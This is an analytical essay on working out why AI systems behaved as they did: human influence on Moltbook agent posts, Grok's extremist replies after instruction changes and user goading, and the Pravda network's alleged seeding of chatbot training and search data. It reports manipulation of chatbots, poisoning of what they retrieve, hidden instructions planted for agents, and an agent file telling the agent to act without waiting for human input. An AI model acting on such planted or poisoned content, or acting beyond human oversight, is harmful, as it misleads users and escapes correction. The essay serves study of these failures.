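Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and to editable text files. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. Another, SKILL.md, came from Moltbook and contained instructions for using the site.

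Within days, screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, promoting cryptocurrencies and preaching a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism had spread around the world. People soon had reasons to doubt that the agents had come up with these ideas themselves. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. The database listed about 1.5 million agents belonging to only 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the viral screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

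These findings show that people could have written or ordered the posts, but not how often they did. To estimate that, Li used a feature of OpenClaw called the heartbeat, which wakes an agent at regular intervals. Moltbook's instructions set a minimum interval of four hours. At each heartbeat, the agent reads the site and decides whether to post. Its owner can also tell it to post at any time, and Li reasoned that such requests would make the timing of its posts irregular.

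Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

**CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval**

If the intervals are 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes, the mean is 30, the standard deviation is about 0.7, and the CoV is about 0.02. Intervals of 5, 120, 8 and 300 minutes have a mean of about 108 and a standard deviation of about 120, so their CoV is about 1.1. Dividing by the mean lets us compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts every day.

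The second version of Li's paper covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents up to February 10. Only 9,838 agents had at least five posts, the minimum for the CoV measure. Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and a CoV above 1 as a sign of human influence. By the counts in the paper's methods section, 15.3% of these agents looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. The results section, which uses a minimum of three posts, gives 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced, figures apparently left over from an earlier analysis of ten days of data. Li says he worked under extreme time pressure, relied heavily on AI tools and may have left errors in the paper.

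### Other reasons for irregular timing

An agent can post irregularly without a person prompting it. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and posts a random quarter of the times it wakes. The gaps between its posts will be 4, 8, 12 or more hours, with a long-run CoV of about 0.87. Li's thresholds would place this agent in the mixed group, although nobody is prompting it.

Agents also have busy and quiet spells. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents over a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. If an agent responded to upvotes by posting at every heartbeat for two days, and then posted only every second day for six days, its CoV would be about 1.4, and Li would class it as human-influenced.

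Regular timing doesn't show that an agent chose its own message, either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that determine an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could write "promote this coin" into the file once, and the agent would then promote it every four hours with a very low CoV. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), one such file even includes an instruction for the agent to act on its own judgment and not wait for human input.

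The CoV therefore measures, at best, whether people interrupted an agent's schedule. Li acknowledges that he did not know the true origin of any post. Researchers who run their own agents could produce posts of known origin by prompting some agents and leaving others alone, then check how well the CoV separates the two groups.

In the ten-day data, Li found some support for the measure in other signs of human influence. The proportion of agents whose owners had Twitter accounts with no followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular posters to 28.5% among the least regular. Promotional content was also more common among less regular posters, but this link with content was no longer statistically significant in the extended data. Li concluded that the main support for the method had to come from the site's shutdown.

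### The shutdown as an experiment

After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's login credentials. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours. His methods section dates it from January 31 to February 3, which implies about 68 hours, but elsewhere he gives a start date of February 1, which would fit the 44-hour figure. When the site returned, owners had to log their agents in again by hand. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had a CoV above 1, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this to mean that the agents people were actively directing had come back first, and that the CoV could identify them.

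The shutdown alone could have produced much of this difference. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. If it has five such intervals before the shutdown and five after, a single 44-hour gap between them raises its CoV to about 1.5. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing this gap. An agent that had posted before the shutdown and returned in the first six hours would have the gap in its record, while one that joined later would not. The early group would then look more irregular than the rest even if no owner had prompted an agent.

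The comparison figure of 36.9% also seems to come from the ten-day data. In the extended data, 54.8% of agents looked human-influenced, which makes the early group less unusual.

Li's other results conflict with the idea that human-directed agents returned first. When he calculated the CoV within three-day windows, 47.9% of the agents active from February 3 to 6, after the gap, looked autonomous, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown. He attributes the rise to agents on a heartbeat resuming before their owners did, which is the opposite of his main claim. This explanation also doesn't fit his account of the login reset, under which every agent needed a person to reconnect it. An owner might reconnect an agent within the hour and then leave it alone for a week, so an early return suggests an attentive owner but is weak evidence of who chose the agent's next post.

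A better test would calculate the CoV separately for the periods before and after the shutdown, then use the labels from the first period to predict who came back early. Li has published his code and derived data, so others could try this.

### Where the viral posts came from

Li traced six phenomena by searching for keywords, finding the earliest match for each, and looking up the timing of its author's posts. He also compared how common each was before and after the shutdown.

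| Phenomenon | Timing of the first author | Fall in frequency after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by people |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably started by people |
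| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts to tell | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to tell | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li emphasises that none of the six trends began with a clearly autonomous agent. But he could classify only four of the first authors, and only about 15% of the 9,838 agents he classified were clearly autonomous. If we picked four of those 9,838 agents at random, the chance that none would be clearly autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%, and the chance that at least three would be irregular is about 39%. Li's result is therefore close to what we would expect if the first authors were typical agents, and it does little to show that people started these trends.

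Another problem is that the search for consciousness used broad keywords, including "awareness" and "existence". Its earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which may have had nothing to do with the posts that became famous. And the CoV describes an author's whole posting history, so it can't show whether a person requested a particular post.

The falls in frequency are larger, but they have several possible explanations. Li argues that anti-human posts nearly disappeared because people had to reconnect their agents and stopped bothering with them. Yet the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the site's own suggestions, fell more steeply than Crustafarianism did. The mix of posts was changing anyway, with promotional posts rising from 20.1% before the breach to 28.0% after the restart. A joke could also have declined because people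 and agents had grown tired of it.

Standing instructions are a plausible cause for more than one of the six. Moltbook's SKILL.md suggested that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life", which could easily lead a language model to write about consciousness. OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md, quoted in *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), includes the line "You're becoming someone." An agent with these files could write about its inner life at a regular heartbeat without a special request from its owner. Li's division of agents into autonomous and human-influenced has no separate category for standing instructions, which resemble the developer's instructions in the Harnley example.

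### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li's evidence of coordination among commenters is much stronger. In the ten-day data, four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments, or 32.4%. Almost all of their comments with a readable date were posted on February 5. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were shorter than a minute.

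In Li's data, the four accounts commented an average of about 12 minutes after a post appeared. If two accounts acted independently, each with a random delay averaging 12 minutes, they would comment within a minute of each other roughly 8% of the time. The observed rate was 75.6%, more than nine times as high. Two independent programs could also produce short gaps if they answered most new posts immediately and a few very late comments raised the average. But the accounts also shared a burst of activity on one day, so coordination is the more likely explanation.

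A search for similar text would have missed this group. Comments by the same account in the group had an average similarity of 0.16, compared with 0.26 for ordinary commenters, on a scale where identical comments score 1. Comments by different accounts in the group were no more alike. Li first concluded that one person ran all four accounts, but the comments varied enough that he then considered whether there were several operators or a deliberately varied set of prompts. Other agents could read this flood of comments, which may have changed what they wrote. But we would need evidence that the operators wanted that effect to call it coordinated manipulation of the agents, and they may only have wanted attention for the accounts.

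### What other researchers made of the agents

Other studies of Moltbook disagree about how much the agents did by themselves. *Agents in the Wild*, by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues, analysed nine days of activity and reported that agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) also treats Moltbook as a community made up only of agents. But *When Agents Talk* reports that people got around the site's checks to run spam campaigns and post hidden instructions for agents. In the data for *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), one account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which suggests automation, but the researchers had not verified that all the accounts were non-human and limited their conclusions accordingly.

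The studies agree more closely on how the agents interacted. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal, and Li found 1.1% in a different sample. Both figures are evidence against a close-knit society of agents. But we can't infer from them who started Crustafarianism, since agents could copy a joke from a shared feed without replying to one another.

Lewis, a philosopher, argues that some agents were genuine because the very short intervals between their comments rule out human puppeteering. On January 28 an account called Dominus posted a long reflection on whether it experienced anything when it learned. That night it also posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, too soon for a person to have typed it. This rules out a person writing each comment by hand, but an owner could have told the agent to discuss consciousness in several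 threads, and software could then have posted all the replies at once. Li also found sub-second gaps among the four high-volume commenters, and took them as traces of scripts that people were running.

Lewis has better evidence about where the agents got their knowledge of Moltbook. The major models in use during the site's first days had finished training before it opened, so the agents must have learned about it from their files, their owners or the posts they read. General musings about machine consciousness could still have come from the background corpus, which contains decades of science fiction and philosophy on the subject. A log of everything Dominus read before its post would show whether its owner had asked for the post, but Li and Lewis had only the public posts and their timestamps.

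## Grok in July 2025: users, instructions or the model?

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when people tag it in posts on his social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, attacked people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been too easy for users to manipulate. xAI later blamed old instructions that a software update had restored by mistake, and some observers suspected that the company had changed the model itself. Outsiders had more evidence than they did with Microsoft's Tay, because xAI had published some of Grok's instructions and identified the lines it blamed.

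### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after an earlier incident. On May 14, Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer and got an explanation of white genocide and an anti-apartheid song. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI did not say who had made it. The company then put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

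The replies were good evidence for this explanation. People asking about baseball had given Grok no reason to mention South Africa, and ordinary training text would not suddenly make it raise the same subject with so many users on one day. But an unauthorised edit can also be targeted manipulation, even if an employee makes it. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, note that they could not use the altered prompt in their tests because xAI never published it.

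### Two sets of instructions

The July incident is harder to explain, partly because Grok's instructions changed twice in about 31 hours and people reading GitHub could see only the first change.

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", without explaining how. A user then asked Grok whether a particular group put subversive themes into Hollywood productions. Grok answered that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" at the major studios, and that critics thought this influenced the content. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* dates this reply to July 5, before either change to the instructions.

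The first change came on Sunday, July 6, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. xAI added lines to the public prompt that told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates the change to Monday.

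The second change came at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 (2 a.m. Eastern on July 8). According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to software upstream of the bot unexpectedly added old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. They told Grok to be "maximally based" (roughly, unapologetic about unpopular opinions) and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

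xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, which puts its end at about 6 p.m. Eastern on July 8. This fits the timeline that Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, compiled for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. At around 6 p.m. Grok was calling its earlier posts an "unacceptable error", and an hour later its account announced that it was removing them. For a while Grok answered only with images, and then it stopped doing that too.

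On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* reports that he unveiled a new model, Grok 4, late that day. xAI published its own explanation overnight on July 11–12.

Reports often merge the two similarly worded sets of instructions. Czopek, writing before xAI's explanation, connects the Hitler posts to the public line about politically incorrect claims. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) attributes the July posts to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for the May incident. Richard Lawler, in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, distinguishes the instructions that xAI blamed from the ones it had added in public a day earlier.

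### What users contributed

Some users subjected Grok to targeted manipulation. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, while others prompted it to write violent rape stories. The article does not describe a shared plan, so we can't tell whether these users coordinated.

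Other hostile posts were probably not written with Grok in mind. One thread began when a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently trying to anger people, called children who had died in floods in Texas "future fascists". Grok then wrote that people with such surnames "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok chose Hitler. The first post was ordinary material that Grok happened to read, and the later question may have been deliberate goading. xAI's explanation, that the old instructions made Grok too susceptible to existing posts, applies to both.

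Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. This is hard to confirm from a screenshot because, as the AI blogger Zvi points out in *No, Grok, No*, a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions.

Grok's own explanations are weak evidence of the cause. Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* quotes one reply to a user during the incident: "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". A chatbot has no special access to its maker's engineering decisions, and this theory could have come from the posts Grok was reading.

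### What an ablation could separate

xAI says it found the cause by ablation. In the statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the company wrote that it had conducted "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three lines. One was the line about not being afraid to offend. Another told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to "reply to the post just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

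According to xAI, these lines sometimes made Grok ignore its core values to be engaging. They also made it reinforce any leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. In particular, the line about tone made it follow the earlier posts when it should have refused.

Engineers could test this by replaying the same questions with the old instructions on or off, and with hostile or neutral earlier posts in the thread. The last four columns of this table show whether we would expect extremist replies under four simple explanations.

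| Old instructions | Earlier posts | Instructions are enough | Hostile posts are enough | It takes both | The model does it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Hostile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On | Neutral | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Off | Hostile | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Off | Neutral | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of the well-known posts of July 8 belong in the first row, where every explanation predicts the same result. Turning the instructions off in a hostile thread, as in the third row, would show whether they were necessary for the extremist replies. If the replies stopped, engineers would still need the test in the second row to learn whether the instructions were enough by themselves or also required hostile posts.

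Real results would be rates, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. In an invented example, engineers collect 1,000 replies in each condition and find 80 extremist replies with both causes present, 5 with only the instructions, 10 with only the hostile posts and 2 with neither. If the effects of the two causes added up, we would expect 5 + 10 − 2 = 13 extremist replies with both present. The other 67 would come from the combination. xAI's description of Grok adopting the leanings of a thread implies a result of this kind.

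xAI's statement gives no rates for any of the four conditions. It names the lines and describes their effects, mostly in threads where users had already posted something objectionable. It doesn't report how Grok behaved in neutral threads with the old instructions on, or how often it still produced extremist replies in hostile threads with them off. Such results could also come out in court. Will Stancil, a target of Grok's violent sexual posts, invited lawyers to sue X and find out why it had written them.

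The statement also doesn't specify whether xAI removed the three lines one at a time or in combination. If either of two lines was enough to cause the behavior on its own, removing one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered, as with the two sources of the false warning about Harnley. Three lines that can each be present or absent give eight combinations, so testing them all with both kinds of thread would take 16 conditions.

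The test should also have covered the July 6 changes to the public prompt. Zvi quotes Wyatt Walls, who experiments with language models, as saying that those changes also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. Without those lines, Grok might have relied more readily on posts in a hostile thread. If xAI removed the old instructions but left the public prompt unchanged, its ablation could show that the old instructions were necessary, but not that the public ones were harmless.

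xAI seems to have suspected the public line at first. It deleted the sentence about politically incorrect claims from GitHub on July 8 or 9; Ars Technica and Neumann and colleagues differ on the date, perhaps because of time zones. But on July 12 it added a similar sentence, so by then its engineers presumably no longer thought that this line was the main cause.

### How Grok behaved at other times

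Public replies from other months give a rough idea of how Grok responds to hostile users without the July combination of instructions. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1.1 million tweets from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. A toxicity detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. In most of these cases, either a user had asked Grok to play a character, or a user had sworn at Grok and it had answered in the same style. In one example, a user insulted Grok with a racial slur, and it gave a profane but factual explanation of why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water.

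Grok could therefore mirror a hostile tone on ordinary days, though it did so rarely and usually by swearing. This makes xAI's account more believable, since an instruction to reflect the tone of a post would strengthen an existing habit. But the dataset doesn't include the instructions Grok was given for each reply, so we can't attribute the habit to the model alone.

It is also a poor record of July 8. The detector found no threats or attacks on people's identity in the whole period, even on that day. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before the team could collect them. The team also halved its sampling rate during July.

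An ablation needs many replies to detect behaviour that occurs in only 0.09% of them. If an engineer turned off the suspect instructions and the bad behaviour continued at that rate, a test of 100 replies would miss it about 91% of the time. The engineer would need roughly 3,300 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

### Was the fault independent of the model?

xAI wrote that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This could mean only that the company had not altered the model on July 7, or it could mean that the model's training played no part in the posts.

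Some evidence supports the narrower claim. Zvi wrote on July 9 that, by all reports, only the public @grok account had gone wrong, while the private version of Grok behaved normally. If both used the same model, the difference must have come from their instructions, the posts they read or the surrounding software. But Walls suspected that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on the public account before its official launch. Read explains in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that the public account had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 later turned out to consult Musk's posts before giving opinions. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Walls was right. If Walls was right, the two versions were running different models, and comparing them reveals little about the instructions.

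The broader claim is much weaker. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of a post and to be engaging, but they did not tell it to praise Hitler. How far a model goes in following such instructions depends on its training. To test the role of training, engineers could give the same instructions and the same hostile thread to an earlier version of Grok or to another company's model. If the other model didn't praise Hitler, Grok's training would be one of the causes, even if nobody had changed the model that week.

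Zvi was very confident that adding the public "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and he suspected that xAI had fine-tuned Grok. He wrote before xAI revealed the deprecated instructions, which explain the mirroring better, so his argument is now less persuasive. Read also thought that changing a prompt was not usually enough, and suggested that training data may have contributed, perhaps including the "divisive facts" that Musk had asked X users to supply in June. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, disagreed and told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. None of the three reports testing other models, although anyone could now do so with the lines that xAI named.

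The Hollywood reply of July 5 is further evidence that the deprecated instructions don't explain everything, because it repeated an antisemitic stereotype more than two days before the update. It was milder than the later posts and came after a leading question, but something else must have produced it: the model, the prompt in force at the time, or whatever Musk's "improvement" had changed. On the evening of July 8, a post on Grok's account also said that xAI could quickly "update the model where training could be improved", which is hard to reconcile with a fault unrelated to the model.

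According to xAI, a different problem that week did involve the model. Users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts when asked its opinion on controversial subjects, although its public prompt did not tell it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI first added a corrective instruction and wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The company was using the prompt to suppress the tendency until it could fix the model.

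### Testing old prompts from GitHub

A public prompt history lets outsiders run their own ablations. New York Times reporters did this with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They put the questions to Grok through the API, a connection for programmers, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. They asked which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

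By July 11, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version that runs without these instructions gave more neutral answers. Comparing the two versions gives good evidence that the public prompts affected Grok's politics, and is a better test than comparing screenshots from different days. But the test used survey questions rather than hostile threads, so it doesn't show that the July 6 prompt caused the praise of Hitler. The deprecated instructions had also entered through other software, so someone rerunning only the published prompts would have missed them.

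Results from the API may not apply to the version most people use, either. In autumn 2025, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* asked Grok 4 to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudoscience.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October the web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no change. The API's mean score was 24.8 both times, so an investigator who relied on the API and the public record would have missed the shift.

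Kröger and Barkett tried a method that needs no access to the prompt. They ask a chatbot the same questions at two times, compare the meanings of the answers, and use a shuffling test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. They tested it on Grok 4, using its published prompt and a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method detected the change in all 37 comparisons where there was one and raised no false alarms in the other 13.

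Someone running this test every few hours in July might have noticed the unpublished change of July 7. But the test requires answers from before the change, and it can't distinguish a new instruction from a new model. Even a typing error in the prompt can trigger it. Kröger and Barkett accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in each comparison, so a daily test of an unchanged chatbot would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

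### "MechaHitler" comes back through search

The weekend after the incident, users found that the $300-a-month Grok 4 Heavy gave its surname as "Hitler". Hayden Field reports in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* that, according to xAI, Grok has no surname, so it searched the web for one and found the viral meme about "MechaHitler".

The cause was different this time, although the behavior looked like a relapse. xAI said that on July 8, old instructions had made Grok follow the posts in a thread. Now the model was retrieving what people had written about that day. Journalists and people making jokes had written this material for other people, so it was part of the background corpus, even though some of the original posts had come from targeted manipulation.

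Retrieval is a more likely explanation than training, because xAI released Grok 4 only a day after the posts, too soon for its training data to include much of the coverage. Engineers could check by turning search off and asking for the surname again. If Grok still answered "Hitler", they would have to look for another cause.

xAI again responded by changing the instructions. As Willison recorded on July 15, the new prompt told Grok that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" about its own identity, and that it should avoid searching for them. The company later added the words "even when asked". The instruction applies only to Grok, and other models can still find the meme when they search the web or train on it.

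## Russia's Pravda network in chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that automatically republish Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels in dozens of languages. It is not linked to the Russian news outlets of the same name. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, accuses the network of publishing false claims to change what chatbots say about the news rather than to reach human readers. NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers.

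Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested chatbots in April 2025 and found that only 5% of answers supported false claims (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They attributed those answers to a shortage of reliable reporting about obscure topics.

Grok gave its surname as "Hitler" after its search found jokes and news reports that people had written for other people. Pravda pages can also reach a chatbot through search, so investigators have to work out whether the publisher wrote them for people or for chatbots.

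### Many articles and few readers

*Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign interference online, gave the first detailed description of the Pravda network. It counted 193 sites, the oldest dating from 2013. The sites carried no original reporting. Software copied posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translated them where necessary. One French article mistranslated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column".

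The five newest sites, for readers of French, German, Polish, Spanish and English, published 152,464 articles in less than three months in the summer of 2023. That November, they averaged about 31,000 visits each, or roughly three visits per new article if they were still publishing at the same rate.

The network has since grown much larger. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) counted 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. Pulse-Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, estimated that output reached 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, up from about 6,000 in 2024.

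The network's enormous output and small readership are the main reason to suspect that it publishes for machines, but they do not prove it. Copying and translating articles by software costs little, so an operator might publish thousands of unread pages just to have something to show a client. The company that built the sites also sells search engine optimisation, the practice of making pages rank higher in search results. An operator who wants people to find the pages through Google would do much the same work as one who wants chatbots to find them.

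### Tying the sites to one operator

People who run dozens of websites usually reuse templates, servers and accounts, which leave the same traces on every site. Investigators look for these shared traces by comparing the sites' live pages, archived copies and registration records.

VIGINUM started from the French site, pravda-fr.com. Its browser icon matched the icon on 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine, which used servers in one block of internet addresses. The agency requested the pravda-fr.com page from all 255 addresses in that block and found the one that supplied it. The same address hosted the other four new sites. Someone had registered 30 of the older sites within a few minutes on one day in November 2018.

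Archived copies of some older sites carried the logo of TigerWeb, a web-development company in Crimea, next to the Russian words for "development and technical support". DFRLab, a research group that worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst, then found the same Google AdSense code on TigerWeb's website and fourteen news sites. An AdSense code identifies the account that collects a site's advertising income, so unrelated owners would have little reason to share one. The older sites and the Pravda sites also load their articles through an identical internal interface.

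DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* ranks the traces that websites share by how easily they could be coincidences. It counts shared tracking codes and email addresses as strong evidence, shared server addresses and page templates as supporting evidence, and a shared hosting company as almost no evidence. The report concerns Storm-1516, a different Russian operation from the Pravda network.

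Eighteen Armenian-language sites gave their images random names drawn from the same unusual set of letters and digits. These sites probably shared a publishing tool, because none of 43 other Armenian news outlets that the researchers checked for comparison named images this way. The researchers also ran their full set of checks on Turkish news sites that had carried some of the same stories and found no meaningful sign of a shared operator.

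The evidence that one operator built much of the Pravda network is therefore strong. But VIGINUM could not say who was paying TigerWeb, which it thought might be a contractor for someone else. A shared advertising account also doesn't show whether the operator intended to influence chatbots.

### LLM grooming and data voids

One explanation for the Pravda network's millions of articles is LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that some of it ends up in language models' training data or in the search results that chatbots retrieve.

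The other explanation is the data void, a topic with little reliable material. Alyukov and colleagues take the idea from research on search engines and apply it to chatbots that search the web. If someone asks about an event that only Pravda sites have covered, the chatbot may retrieve a Pravda page for lack of a better source.

A data void explains why the search software chose a page, while grooming explains why someone published it, although researchers often treat the two as rival explanations. A propagandist could publish a story for chatbots and succeed only where no reliable outlet had written about the subject. NewsGuard has used both explanations. Its co-chief executive, Crovitz, blamed the lack of better sources in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* in October 2024, five months before the company accused the network of grooming.

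Pravda's false claims could reach a chatbot's answers through training or web search. Developers may have trained models on Pravda pages from web archives, in which case a false claim could appear even with search turned off. Most audits test chatbots with search on, so auditors cannot tell whether a claim came from the training data or the search results.

### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports at least 207 such claims, many of them about Ukraine. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

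Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding scheme, the rules for deciding which answers count as repeating a claim, and for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters. They also write that it mixed up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. This last criticism is hard to assess because the published breakdown counts debunking separately. Outsiders would need the coded answers to check it.

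The network also copies almost everything it publishes. A false story on a Pravda site has usually already appeared on Telegram or in a Russian news agency's report, and a chatbot could have picked it up there. The 33.5% figure therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims that the network had also spread. To show that the network caused an answer, an investigator needs at least a citation of one of its pages, and preferably a log of what the chatbot retrieved.

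NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the result, because it launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence at the same time. That is a reason to want the full data, though it doesn't make the figure wrong. In its announcement, NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence that someone had the idea, but he runs a different network, so it is little evidence of why TigerWeb's sites exist.

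### The test of 416 answers

On April 22, 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. To allow for random variation, they asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers in total.

They then coded each answer by hand for whether it supported the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site. 21 answers (5%) supported the claim, and 34 (8%) cited Pravda. Four did both, using a Pravda link as support. Of the other 30 that cited the network, ten described conflicting reports, ten called the claim unverified, nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, and one warned that Pravda itself was a disinformation outlet.

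The questions were of three kinds. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists how many citations each one produced.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Narrow claims that matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues consider NewsGuard's questions highly specific too, so all 34 citations came from narrow questions. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all types of question, and that data voids explain the pattern better.

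The 34 citations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only five questions and 28 of them are from Copilot. Copilot cited Pravda all eight times it was asked about each of three topics: an official accused of stealing $46 million, NATO facilities in Odesa, and American biological weapons in Armenia. If five of the 13 questions had attracted citations by chance, the probability that none of the three broad questions would be among them is about 20%. The paper reports a statistically significant link between the narrow questions and citations (p < .05), but repeated answers to the same question provide less information than answers to different ones.

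Two of the questions make a better comparison. When the researchers asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim the media had widely debunked, none of the 32 answers cited Pravda. When they changed "Ukraine" to "Armenia", Copilot cited it every time. A narrower question about two dozen CIA laboratories in Ukraine also produced no citations of Pravda, although a Pravda site had published that story. This supports the idea that good coverage of a subject keeps Pravda pages out of the answers.

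Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site. It supported the false claim in seven of its 52 answers (13.5%) in each city. The researchers think the chatbots are unlikely to have invented these answers, partly because different chatbots supported the same claims. Gemini could instead have learned a claim in training, read it on a page that it did not cite, or agreed with the question. Neither grooming by Pravda nor a data void has been shown to explain most of the false answers in this test.

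### Would grooming look any different?

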